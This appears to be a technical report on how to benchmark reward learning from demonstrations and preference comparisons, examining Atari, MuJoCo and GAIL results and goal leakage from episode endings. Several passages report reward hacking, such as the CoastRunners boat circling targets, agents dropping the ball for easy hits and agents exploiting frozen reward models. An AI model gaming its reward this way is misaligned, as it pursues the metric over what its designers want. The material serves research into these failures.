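# Benchmarks for learning from demonstrations and preferences when many tasks are possible

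## What a test of reward learning has to measure

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program works out what it should do from human input. The input is usually either demonstrations, in which a person performs the task, or preference comparisons, in which a person judges which of two examples of behaviour is better. Researchers test these methods in artificial environments such as Atari games, simulated robots, Minecraft and virtual kitchens. If the environment makes the goal obvious, a program can score well without learning anything from the human. A fair test therefore needs an environment in which several tasks are possible, and a way to measure how much of the score is due to the human input.

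For a robot that clears a dinner table, the agent is the robot's control program, and the environment is the kitchen, including the plates and dishwasher. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and sends back an action, such as a motor command. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on observations. An episode is one evening's clearing, from the first plate until the robot stops, and a trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in that episode. A reward function assigns a number to each step, such as +1 when a dirty plate enters the dishwasher and −5 when a plate breaks. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries out actions and adjusts its policy to make the total reward as large as possible.

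Writing a reward function by hand is harder than it looks. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire and crashed into other boats, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) attributes such failures to treating the reward function as the definition of right behaviour in every situation, when it is only one piece of evidence about what the designer wanted. Demonstrations and comparisons provide more evidence. For example, most people who play CoastRunners try to finish the race, and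 a recording of their play would show that.

### Cloning, inverse reinforcement learning and preferences

The simplest way to use a demonstration is to copy it. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the observation at each recorded moment. In the notation of *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, training minimises the average of −log π(a | h, g), where π is the policy, a the demonstrated action, h what the agent has observed and g a description of the task. This makes the policy more likely to do what the person did, but it does not produce a reward function. A low error on the recordings does not guarantee success, because the robot may reach situations that no demonstration covers. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that has learned to merge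 from a few demonstrations, meets an aggressive driver unlike any in the recordings, and causes an accident by following the demonstrations faithfully.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the same recordings and looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is near-optimal, then trains the agent on that reward. IRL is attractive because the reward can in principle transfer to conditions that the demonstrator never met. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a cloned policy, by contrast, is tied to the conditions of its training.

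Preference learning suits tasks that people can recognise but cannot easily perform, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. In the method of Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, three processes run side by side. The agent acts and produces trajectories; a person watches pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one; and a neural network fits a reward function to the choices so far, which the agent then tries to maximise. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old formula for paired comparisons:

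P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Here R_A and R_B are the sums of the estimated rewards over all the steps of clips A and B. Suppose the robot stows three plates in clip A and one in clip B, and the current estimates give R_A = 3 and R_B = 1. Then exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(1) about 2.7, so the predicted probability that the person picks A is 20.1/22.8, or 0.88. If the person picks A, the network's penalty is −ln 0.88 = 0.13. If the person picks B, the penalty is 2.13, and training shifts the estimated rewards to make that answer more probable. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because people make mistakes even when the difference between clips is obvious. That assumption lowers the predicted probability from 0.88 to 0.84.

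The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums, so totals of 103 and 101 would also give 0.88. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore cannot determine where the zero of the reward scale lies. This ambiguity does less damage than others, and it is harmless if every episode has the same length, because adding the same bonus to every step then favours no behaviour over another.

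### Why the same behaviour fits several rewards

Suppose everything on the table was dirty on the evening of the demonstration, and the person put all of it into the dishwasher. This behaviour is perfect for both "wash the dirty dishes" and "empty the table into the dishwasher". The next evening, a clean wooden fruit bowl stands among the plates, and only the second task requires putting it in the dishwasher. The recording gives no reason to favour either task, and a hundred more recordings of evenings when everything was dirty would not help.

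*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) works with the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that the demonstrations don't rule out. For a perfect demonstrator, a reward belongs to the set if no other behaviour would earn more under it than the demonstrated one. The set always includes the reward that gives every step the same number, which is useless because it makes all behaviour equally good. Additional demonstrators can shrink the set, and Kim and colleagues prove that it strictly shrinks when a new demonstrator spends enough time in situations that the earlier ones never visited and is known to be close enough to optimal. The constant reward stays in the set however many demonstrators are added, so a learner needs an extra rule for choosing within the set.

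This problem is called partial identifiability. It persists even with infinite data, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), but it often does not matter, because all the plausible rewards may lead to the same outcome in a given application. The table robot can confuse its two tasks for years without consequence if nobody ever leaves a clean bowl out. For the same reason, a test in the original scene cannot detect the confusion. To find out which task the agent has learned, an experimenter needs a test variant, a changed scene in which the candidate tasks call for different actions.

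Changing the scene during the demonstrations also helps. Villin and colleagues describe two features of a reward that no number of demonstrations in a single environment can reveal. One is the reward attached to places that nobody can reach there. The other is any set of bonuses that cancel out, such as a point for lifting a plate and a point deducted for setting it down. They build on earlier theoretical work showing that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity if the expert's randomness follows a known rule. Their method lets the learner choose the environment for each demonstration, and in their experiments it produced equally transferable rewards from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. A benchmark that records every demonstration in one fixed scene and scores the agent in another may therefore require information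 that the recordings do not contain. If an agent succeeds anyway, its success depends partly on assumptions built into the learner.

A preference comparison can directly test the point on which two tasks differ. If one clip shows the robot washing the fruit bowl and the other shows it leaving the bowl alone, a single answer separates two tasks that a hundred demonstrations could not. But comparisons can also fail to distinguish rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, a 2022 paper on the summed-reward assumption behind the formula above, constructs small worlds in which two rewards recommend different actions at the starting point yet produce identical preferences. Even error-free answers about single steps reveal only how the steps rank, not whether two small gains together outweigh one large one. Demonstrations and comparisons leave different ambiguities, so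 combining them can remove some that would remain with either alone. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives this as one motive for methods that use both.

### Task inference and the prior

Task inference means working out from human input which of several possible tasks the person wants. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, states what an ideal learner would do:

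P(task | input, environment) ∝ P(input | task, environment) × P(task | environment)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The learner multiplies the two factors for each task and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The middle factor is the likelihood, the probability that a person who wanted this task would have given this input. Bıyık and colleagues use a common model in which the likelihood of a demonstration grows with exp(β × R), where R is the demonstration's total reward under the candidate task and β is how reliably the person acts on that reward. When β is zero, the demonstrations carry no information.

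Suppose the table robot initially assigns probability 0.5 to each of its two possible tasks, "wash the dirty dishes" and "empty the table". A demonstration on an evening when all the dishes are dirty is equally likely under both tasks, so it doesn't change the probabilities. Then the person clears the dirty dishes but leaves a clean bowl on the table. If that has probability 0.9 under "wash the dirty dishes" and 0.1 under "empty the table", the robot's probability for "wash the dirty dishes" rises to 0.9.

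The last factor in the formula, the prior, is what the learner believes before any human input arrives, and it depends on the environment. In a kitchen, many tasks are plausible. In a simulation, ending the episode whenever the robot falls over is a hint that the robot should stay upright, and Christiano and colleagues removed such endings from their test environments for this reason. In this report, goal leakage means any such hint from the environment. Few practical learners compute a prior explicitly, but an agent that tends to explore, or to avoid ending episodes early, will act as if it had one.

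Two hypothetical environments show how much uncertainty about the human's task can vary. In the first, one task has a prior probability of 0.95 and the only alternative has 0.05, so the uncertainty is 0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05), or about 0.29 bits. An agent that ignores the human and pursues the likelier task will be right 95% of the time. In the second, eight tasks are equally likely, so the uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and an agent that ignores the human will be right one time in eight.

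A comparison between two clips supplies at most 1 bit, as Bıyık and colleagues note, so identifying one of the eight tasks takes at least three comparisons. Three are enough only if each splits the remaining candidates in half and is answered without error. Real answers are noisier. If the person picks the clip that fits the task with probability 0.88, as in the worked example above, an evenly splitting comparison supplies only about 0.47 bits, and gathering 3 bits takes more than six answers. A high success rate is possible in the first environment without any task inference, but would be hard to explain without it in the second.

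### Hiding the reward and scoring on it

Most experiments on reward learning follow the same protocol. The experimenter takes an existing reinforcement-learning benchmark with a known reward function and hides that function from the learner, which trains on human input instead. The experimenter then uses the hidden reward to score the learner's behaviour, often reporting the result next to the score of an agent trained on the true reward.

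The hidden reward can also replace the human. A simulated teacher answers each comparison by checking which clip earns more reward, so it can give thousands of answers without human effort, and every experiment is repeatable. Christiano and colleagues used both human contractors and a simulated teacher of this kind. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) generates ratings and preferences from the environment's reward and measures performance on that same reward, which the learner never observes. *PB²* (2025) does the same, but its teacher answers at random when two trajectories earn nearly the same reward, a rough imitation of human inconsistency. When a task has no reward function, as with the backflip, someone has to judge the behaviour. The Minecraft competition of Shah and colleagues uses human judgement as its only measure.

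The protocol's weakness is its choice of benchmark. Shah and colleagues argue that environments designed to be hard for reinforcement learning need not be good tests of learning from people, because the environment alone may supply the goal. In that case, a score near that of the true-reward agent is weak evidence that the agent learned from people. The experimenter also needs a no-feedback baseline, which is the score of an agent that receives no information about the task from a human or a reward. Only the margin above that baseline can count as evidence that the human input helped.

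Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured such margins for offline learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed store of recorded trajectories without acting in the environment. They replaced every reward in the store with zero, or with the average reward, and trained as usual. One of their environments is a small maze, where the recordings show a ball travelling to randomly chosen places and the hidden reward favours one goal. Training on the true reward scored 104.4, training on the constant reward 56.5, and a random policy 49.5. On a scale where the random policy is 0 and the true reward is 100, the constant reward scored about 13 and a reward learned from at most 15 comparisons by a simulated teacher scored 93.5, so the comparisons contributed about 80 points. The same calculation can also rule out a benchmark.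 On one set of recordings of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the constant reward scored slightly higher than the true one.

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) reports good behaviour from zero, random and even negated rewards across dozens of such datasets, and recommends that every offline evaluation include training runs with wrong rewards. In all these offline results, however, the recordings may come from agents that were pursuing the goal, and Shin and colleagues show that with zero rewards one of their learning algorithms reduces to plain behavioural cloning. An offline baseline of this sort therefore combines what the recordings reveal about the goal with any leakage from the environment, and the margin above it measures what the preferences add to the recordings.

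A more direct check is to keep the environment and the recordings fixed and change only what the person wants. Shin and colleagues did this in a maze without inner walls. Using the same recordings of point-to-point journeys, they trained the agent with different sets of preferences to circle clockwise, circle counter-clockwise, trace a Z or stay near the top. They also adapted CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a cart, so that episodes no longer ended when the pole fell. In random recordings 200 steps long, the pole stood upright for 23 steps on average. After training on preferences for balancing, it stood upright for 111. After training on preferences for spinning the pole counter-clockwise, the agent spun it that way for 190 steps, compared with 72 in the recordings. The environment and the recordings were the same in both cases, so they can't explain why the agent balanced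 the pole in one and spun it in the other.

### Three meanings of "many tasks"

Benchmarks often advertise the number of tasks they contain, and the number can refer to quite different arrangements.

Under separate training, the experimenter trains a new agent for each task. Shah and colleagues ask for this in their competition, which has four Minecraft tasks. Testing a method on many tasks shows that it is not tailored to a single problem, but how much each agent has to infer about its task depends on what else it could do in that world. A hundred rooms with one lever each and nothing else to do would provide a hundred tasks but require almost no task inference, whereas a single task in a world as open as Minecraft can require a good deal.

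Under instruction, one agent handles many tasks and is told which one to do, usually in a sentence. In the cloning formula, this is the description g. The demonstrations teach the agent how to carry out instructions, and the instruction specifies the current task. A failure may therefore come from misreading the instruction or carrying it out badly, and it provides little evidence about the agent's ability to infer intent from behaviour. Reward models for text mostly face this type of test. In RewardBench, for example, as *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes it, each prompt already states the task and comes with one preferred and one rejected answer.

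Under inference, the agent has to identify an unnamed task from human input. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent test of this. A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, was trained on a varied collection of tasks and then given a new one with a small set of preference comparisons. It had to act well using only those comparisons, without further training. A reward function that the network never saw generated the preferences and was used to score its behavior. On navigation and robot-control problems, among others, the results came close to those of comparable methods that do see rewards. The experiment assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. The network could therefore learn a good Bayesian prior beforehand, and its score measures how well it identifies a task within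 a familiar family. A task from outside that family would be a harder test.

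## Atari games

The Arcade Learning Environment is free software that lets a program play games written for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (*The Arcade Learning Environment*, 2012) built it on an emulator, which imitates the console on an ordinary computer. At each step the agent receives the screen, an image 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and sends back one of 18 joystick actions. The software usually sets the reward to the points gained since the previous frame. An episode starts with a reset and lasts until the game ends.

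Bellemare and colleagues wanted to measure general competence. They argued that the tasks should be varied, interesting enough to represent practical problems, and made by independent parties to avoid experimenter bias. Atari offered over 500 commercial games, from shooters to puzzles. The emulator can also run at up to 6,000 frames per second, a hundred times the speed of the console.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes growing attention to the platform and well-publicised successes on it, above all Deep Q-Networks (DQN), a neural-network method for learning to play. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), most reinforcement learning publications by then tested their methods on these games, and the paper uses them too because its results would otherwise be hard to compare with earlier work.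 Researchers on reward learning had another reason to use the games, because each one already has a score that can serve as the hidden reward.

### Seven games learned from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues tested their preference-learning method on seven Atari games: BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

1. An untrained agent plays, and a person compares 500 pairs of clips from its play. Each clip lasts 1.7 seconds.
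2. Three neural networks each fit a reward function to a different random sample of the answers. The average of their rescaled outputs is the learned reward.
3. The agent trains to maximise the learned reward, with 16 copies of the game running in parallel.
4. From the new play, the software draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs and shows the person the pairs on which the three networks disagree most.
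5. The networks continue training on the latest 3,000 answers while the agent continues to play. Questions become rarer as training goes on, and the run stops after 50 million steps.

Contractors played the game for five minutes before comparing clips. They picked the clip in which better things happened, or answered "tie" or "can't tell". They had a short guide to what counted as good play. In Pong, a version of table tennis, it was good to knock the ball past the opponent's paddle and bad to let it past one's own. The contractors were therefore passing on a goal that the experimenters had given them rather than one of their own, and that goal closely followed the score.

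With 3,300 comparisons from a simulated teacher, the agent matched or nearly matched one trained on the true score in BeamRider and Pong. In Seaquest and Q*bert it learned more slowly but eventually came close. It never caught up in Space Invaders or in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. It still improved a good deal in both, often clearing the first level of Space Invaders and scoring 20 in Breakout, or 50 with enough comparisons.

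Human contractors gave 5,500 answers per game. In most games, these worked as well as or slightly worse than the same number of simulated answers, and often about as well as 40 per cent fewer. Q*bert and Enduro were clear exceptions. In Q*bert, where short clips can be confusing, the agent trained by people failed to clear the first level. In Enduro, a car race, the agent trained by people beat the one trained on the true score. An agent that drives at random seldom overtakes another car, so it rarely earns the points it could learn from, but the contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. The results with human answers come from one run per game, while those for the other agents are averages of three runs.

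### What the end of an episode gives away

Episode endings leak the goal, as Christiano and colleagues found, because of the way a reinforcement learner adds up future rewards. It multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ, the discount factor, is slightly below 1, and it counts nothing after the episode ends. Suppose every step earns the same reward r, so that the reward function contains no information about the game. An agent that survives for T more steps then collects

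r × (1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

Christiano and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99 for Atari. If the reward r is 1 at every step, an agent that dies after 100 steps gets a discounted return of about 63, and one that never dies gets 100. The agent therefore learns to stay alive, which brings points in many games. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) reports that a reward of +1 for every step alive and 0 on death is enough for a high score in Breakout. If r is −1, the two returns become about −63 and −100, so the agent tries to die as soon as it can.

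Preference learning is especially vulnerable to this effect because the comparisons do not determine where zero lies on the reward scale. Two learned rewards could fit the answers equally well even if one is positive at every step, which would make the agent try to stay alive, and the other is negative at every step, which would make it try to die.

Christiano and colleagues therefore stopped telling the agent when it had lost a life or when the game was over. The emulator still restarted the game, but the learner treated the restart as one more step in a single endless episode. A constant reward of 1 then adds up to 100 whatever the agent does, so it favours no behaviour. When the simulated teacher answered, they replaced the end of the game with a penalty in every game except Pong, and the agent had to learn about the penalty from the comparisons. They also covered the score display, since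 a network could have read the reward from it. They hid the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro too.

After these changes, according to Christiano and colleagues, the agent could learn what it ought to do only from human feedback and from information in the environment itself. The environment turned out to provide a lot of this information.

### Playing for novelty alone

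Burda and colleagues trained agents on 48 Atari games without any game reward and without any signal at the end of an episode. The agents ran on curiosity, a reward that an agent generates for itself whenever it fails to predict what happens next. In symbols, the reward for a step is

‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖²

Here x_t is the screen at step t, a_t is the action, and φ is a network that condenses a screen into a shorter list of numbers. The agent uses the function f to predict that list for the next screen. As f improves, familiar parts of the game stop producing reward, and the agent has to look for new ones. Burda and colleagues tried two main versions of φ. One had fixed random weights, and the other was trained to identify which action had led from one screen to the next.

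The agents with the learned network collected more game points than a randomly acting agent in 75 per cent of the games, and those with the random network did so in 70 per cent. In some games their scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score itself. In Breakout, for example, each brick that disappears leaves a more complicated wall, which makes the next bounces harder to predict and so more rewarding. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. The agent therefore learns to keep the ball in play and break bricks, although it isn't directly rewarded for either. For the same reason, an agent still has a reason to avoid dying when the end-of-episode signal is hidden, because dying sends it back to the familiar opening screen.

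When curious agents played both sides of Pong, their rallies grew so long that they eventually broke the emulator. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at guiding players through the task, so an agent that seeks novelty often scores points too. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, however, a curious agent can do worse than a random one.

If a reward for novelty is enough to raise an Atari score, a learned reward can be quite wrong and still raise it. For example, a network that had learned only that a moving ball is better than an empty screen might train a respectable Breakout player. The score would then show that the person's comparisons had helped the agent, but not that the network had learned what the person wanted.

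The 75 per cent figure counts any improvement over random play, however small. Burda and colleagues also used a different learning algorithm from Christiano and colleagues, so the scores in the two papers are not directly comparable. A proper comparison would train the same agent for the same time on human preferences, on a constant reward and on curiosity. The constant reward would show whether the episode structure leaks information about the task, and curiosity would show how far the game's design leads any active player towards points. Christiano and colleagues did not report either of these no-feedback baselines.

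### Adding demonstrations

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) addresses two weaknesses of learning from preferences. Comparisons supply only a few hundred bits of information per hour, and an agent that explores badly produces clips with nothing worth preferring. Training therefore began with demonstrations by an expert game tester, with between about 12 and 84 minutes of play per game.

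The agent first copied the demonstrations by behavioural cloning. An annotator then compared clips of its play, and a reward model learned from these comparisons. The rest of the procedure resembled the earlier one, except that the agent kept the demonstrations in its memory and continued to train on them. In some runs, the software also generated comparisons by pairing clips of the agent's early play with clips from the demonstrations and marking the demonstration as better.

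Ibarz and colleagues kept six of the earlier games and dropped Space Invaders, for which they had no demonstrations. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which a player has to explore for a long time before scoring any points. A full run used 6,800 comparisons, which would take a person about nine hours, but a simulated teacher answered in most runs. The table gives average scores for the demonstrator and two agents. One agent was trained with demonstrations, simulated answers and automatic comparisons. The other used a closely related algorithm with the demonstrations and the true score. In Pong the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, from −21 to 21.

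| Game | Demonstrator | Demonstrations and preferences | Demonstrations and true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

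In Pong, the demonstrator lost by eight points on average, so a perfect copy would have lost too, but the trained agent won by 19. The preference comparisons must have contributed something that the demonstrations lacked. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games.

The demonstrations helped most in the games that require exploration. Without them, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, no matter how many comparisons the simulated teacher answered. Only part of this gain comes from better task inference. The demonstrations also lead the agent to the first key or treasure, and if it never gets there, the teacher never sees a clip of the event that earns points. A map of the level might have helped in much the same way without conveying anything about what the person wanted.

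The result in Seaquest was poor because of the fix for episode endings, in which Ibarz and colleagues replaced the end of the game with a small penalty. The player steers a submarine that must surface for air, and an agent that stays down runs out of air and loses the game. The agent could more than make up for the penalty by shooting enemies in the time it saved by not surfacing. The comparisons also did not show how much more the game rewards collecting divers and bringing them to the surface. A choice between rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same answer as a choice between 10 and 100, so a learner can infer the size of the difference only if other comparisons happen to include clips with rewards in between.

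### When the person and the score disagree

To see what the reward model had learned, Ibarz and colleagues added up the learned reward and the true reward over the same stretches of a trained agent's play and plotted one total against the other. They did this for stretches of 25 steps (1.7 seconds) and 1,000 steps (a little over a minute). If the learned reward differs from the true reward only in scale and zero point, all the dots lie on a straight line.

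With simulated answers, the relationship between the model's output and the game score was reasonably close to linear in most games, especially over longer stretches. With human answers, the fit was good in Enduro. In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its tiles, the model did not distinguish one tile from two within a short clip, but the errors evened out over a minute. In Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, the human-trained model did not match the score, and agents trained by people did clearly worse than agents trained by the simulated teacher.

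Random mistakes explain part of the gap. The annotators mislabelled between 5 and 10 per cent of pairs. When Ibarz and colleagues added errors at that rate to the simulated answers, performance barely fell in most games, though it did fall in Montezuma's Revenge. They argue that the rest of the gap arises because the reward function a person wants to teach may differ from the game's. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator punished deaths, which don't reduce the score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent then learned that dropping the ball was sometimes worthwhile, because the restart offered an easy hit.

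Even if the annotators had a different goal in mind, these agents probably did not learn it correctly. An annotator who values hitting the ball presumably does not want the agent to drop it on purpose. Ibarz and colleagues describe the human answers partly as attempts at reward shaping, in which a teacher rewards promising steps toward a goal as well as the goal itself. A learner that treats every answer as a statement about the final goal will misinterpret such a teacher's answers. The instructions that Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors for Breakout may also have contributed, because they mentioned hitting the ball first and breaking the blocks second. In addition, a clip of under two seconds can easily show a hit without its result.

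The disagreement makes the game score hard to use as a measure. An agent that did exactly what its annotator wanted could lose points for it, and the score alone would not distinguish this success from a failure to learn. But the disagreement is also some of the best evidence that preferences affect behaviour on Atari at all. Agents trained by the simulated teacher and by human annotators learned different habits, even though the game and the demonstrations were the same. Goal leakage from the game cannot explain that difference, although each human result comes from a single run.

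Reward models also proved unreliable on play unlike what they had been trained on. When Ibarz and colleagues froze a successful reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch, the predicted reward in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye rose while the true score collapsed. Similarly, when Christiano and colleagues collected every comparison at the start of training in Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. In both papers, asking for new comparisons during training largely prevented such failures, because a person could mark down an exploit once it appeared in the clips.

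### Few reasonable goals, and some unusual ones

Rohin Shah, the lead organiser of the Minecraft competition, objects that games like these often allow only a few reasonable goals. In Pong, a player either returns the ball or loses the point. The prior therefore favours one task from the start, and comparisons add little information about which task is intended. Shah and colleagues add that in many Atari games an agent gets stuck or dies if it does not take the actions needed to win, so it sees little of the game unless it plays roughly as the designer intended.

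One reply is that the number of goals depends on what people ask for as well as on the game. Bellemare and colleagues observed that people often play without trying to maximise the score. An experimenter could therefore keep the game and ask for something unusual, or alter the game so that its usual goal is no longer obvious.

Christiano and colleagues had already tried the first option in Enduro, where they asked for a car that keeps level with the others. After they had answered about 1,300 comparisons themselves, the agent stayed almost exactly even with other moving cars for a substantial part of each episode, although changes in the background confused it. With ordinary instructions, an agent in the same game learned to overtake. Since only the person's wishes had changed, this is good evidence of task inference, and much better than another high score in the ordinary race would have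 been. The evidence would be stronger with a count of how often an agent without feedback happens to drive level.

Losing at Pong is a less demanding request. An experimenter could simulate a teacher who wants the agent to lose by reversing every answer of the usual simulated teacher. But an agent that never moved its paddle would also lose, and would score almost as well as one that had learned from the preferences. At most, the experiment would show that the agent can tell whether the teacher wants it to win or lose, which takes one bit of information.

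Breakout allows many possible tasks. For example, a person might want the ball to break the bricks in some of the six coloured rows and spare the others. There are 2⁶ = 64 such preferences, or 6 bits if all are equally likely. Some are harder to satisfy because the ball reaches the lower rows first, but nothing in the game indicates which one the person has. If the player no longer lost a life for dropping the ball, the game would reveal even less about how to play. An agent that spared the right rows after a few dozen comparisons would have inferred a good deal about what the person wants.

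Shah thinks researchers could make such changes and easily improve on the standard games, but he is not very enthusiastic because he expects the altered games to remain unrealistic in some way that matters. His objection is about which tests are worth building. Altered games may still be able to test task inference, as the Enduro result suggests.

But there are reasons to share his doubt. An experimenter who invents the goal loses the independence that made Atari attractive as a benchmark. A rule about coloured bricks also takes only a few lines to program, so the test works only if everyone agrees not to write the reward function by hand. Reward learning is most useful where nobody knows how to write one. Knowledge of what people usually want would not help a learner here either, because hardly anyone cares about rows of bricks.

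### What the games still measure

Atari remains a good test when there is no doubt about which task is intended. Runs are cheap and quick. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for five hours of human labour at the US minimum wage. A run by Ibarz and colleagues lasted 50 million steps, or 200 million frames, which would take more than five weeks on the original console but about nine hours on a single emulator at full speed. Because the score is available at every step, researchers can also introduce errors into the answers at a known rate, or check a learned reward against the true one, as Ibarz and colleagues did.

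Results on Atari games are less comparable than they seem. Machado and colleagues found that evaluation methods had become very diverse, and the choice of learning algorithm can matter more than the human input. Ibarz and colleagues repeated the preferences-only experiment of Christiano and colleagues with an algorithm based on DQN instead of A3C. In Enduro, their agent scored 1,600 with 6,800 simulated answers, while the earlier agent scored 0 with 5,500. In BeamRider, their agent scored 3,000 and the earlier one 10,000. Differences this large reflect how well an algorithm explores and optimises more than how well it infers a goal.

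Current work uses the games mainly to test how well an agent carries out a task. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes seven of them in an imitation benchmark, alongside two suites of simulated control tasks, and reports scores as a percentage of an expert's. Its agent, Mirror, learns to turn video plans into actions. When the plans came from an expert player, Mirror matched the expert on Atari overall and beat it by 10 per cent in Assault and 25 per cent in Zaxxon, partly because the expert kept pressing the fire button to no effect. The plan shows the agent what should happen next, so the score measures how well it finds the right joystick movements, not how well it infers the task. The paper uses Minecraft for tasks whose goals are hard to specify.

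## Simulated robot control: MuJoCo, Meta-World and B-Pref

MuJoCo is a physics simulator that computes how jointed bodies move when motors turn their joints and their feet touch the ground. Reinforcement learning researchers use it mainly for the locomotion tasks in OpenAI Gym, a library of test environments. The bodies include Hopper, a single leg with three motors; Walker, a pair of legs; HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner; Ant, a four-legged body; and Humanoid, a human figure with 17 motors. At each step, the agent receives numbers such as joint angles and speeds (11 for Hopper and 376 for Humanoid) and sends back a force for each motor.

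The tasks have similar rewards, which increase with speed in one direction and decrease slightly with effort. Most also include a bonus for every step on which the robot has not fallen, and a fall usually ends the episode. In Hopper the bonus is 1 point per step and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a robot that stood still would score about 1,000. The bodies differ a great deal in how hard they are to control, but the desired behaviour is nearly always to run forward without falling over, which someone could guess without seeing a demonstration.

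### Imitation with a discriminator

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, which trains an agent until its behaviour is hard to tell apart from an expert's, without first searching for a reward function that explains the expert.

1. The agent acts in the environment with its current policy.
2. A neural network called the discriminator learns to tell the agent's steps from the expert's. For each combination of state and action it outputs D, the estimated probability that the step came from the expert.
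3. The agent receives a reward of −ln(1 − D) for each step, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of it. A step with D = 0.9 earns 2.30, and one with D = 0.1 earns 0.11.
4. The cycle repeats with the new policy. In the ideal case, the agent ends up in each state, and takes each action there, as often as the expert does.

Ho and Ermon made their experts by training agents on the true reward, then gave GAIL recordings of about 50 steps each. On Hopper, a random policy scored 14 and the expert 3,571. With four recordings, behavioural cloning scored 51 and GAIL 3,614. Cloning needed 25 recordings to reach 3,384. GAIL's score alone does not show that its discriminator had captured the expert's objective from about 200 steps.

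### A reward that says nothing

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested GAIL without demonstrations by fixing the discriminator's output at 0.5. The agent therefore received the same reward at every step, −ln(1 − 0.5) = ln 2, or about 0.69, whatever it did. It still scored about 1,000 on Hopper, which Kostrikov and colleagues put at roughly a third of expert performance (it is 28 per cent of the score of Ho and Ermon's expert). This was better than behavioural cloning, which did use demonstrations.

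As in the Atari games, this happens because the episode ends when the robot falls, so a constant positive reward adds up to more the longer the robot stays up. The agent learns not to fall, and the true reward happens to give 1 point for each step without a fall. The score matches what a motionless robot would earn, but we can't tell from the score alone whether the agent stood still or shuffled forward.

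Another common form of the GAIL reward is ln D, which is −0.69 when D is 0.5. Every extra step then lowers the agent's total reward, so the best policy is to fall immediately.

A reward computed from a trained discriminator has the same bias. The discriminator's output D lies between 0 and 1, so −ln(1 − D) is never negative and ln D is never positive, whatever the demonstrations contain. The experimenter's choice of formula therefore affects how long the agent tries to make the episode last, since the first rewards prolonging it and the second rewards ending it early. Kostrikov and colleagues conclude that good performance is hard to credit to the learned reward, because a reinforcement learner can often solve such tasks with any reward that is always positive. Shah and colleagues cite the Hopper result among their reasons for moving to Minecraft.

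The result casts doubt on GAIL's scores only in tasks where survival and success go together, such as Hopper. HalfCheetah's episodes always run to their full length, so a constant reward favours no behaviour there. With four demonstrations, GAIL scored 4,516 on HalfCheetah, compared with 4,463 for the expert and −494 for behavioural cloning. GAIL must have learned the direction and gait from the demonstrations.

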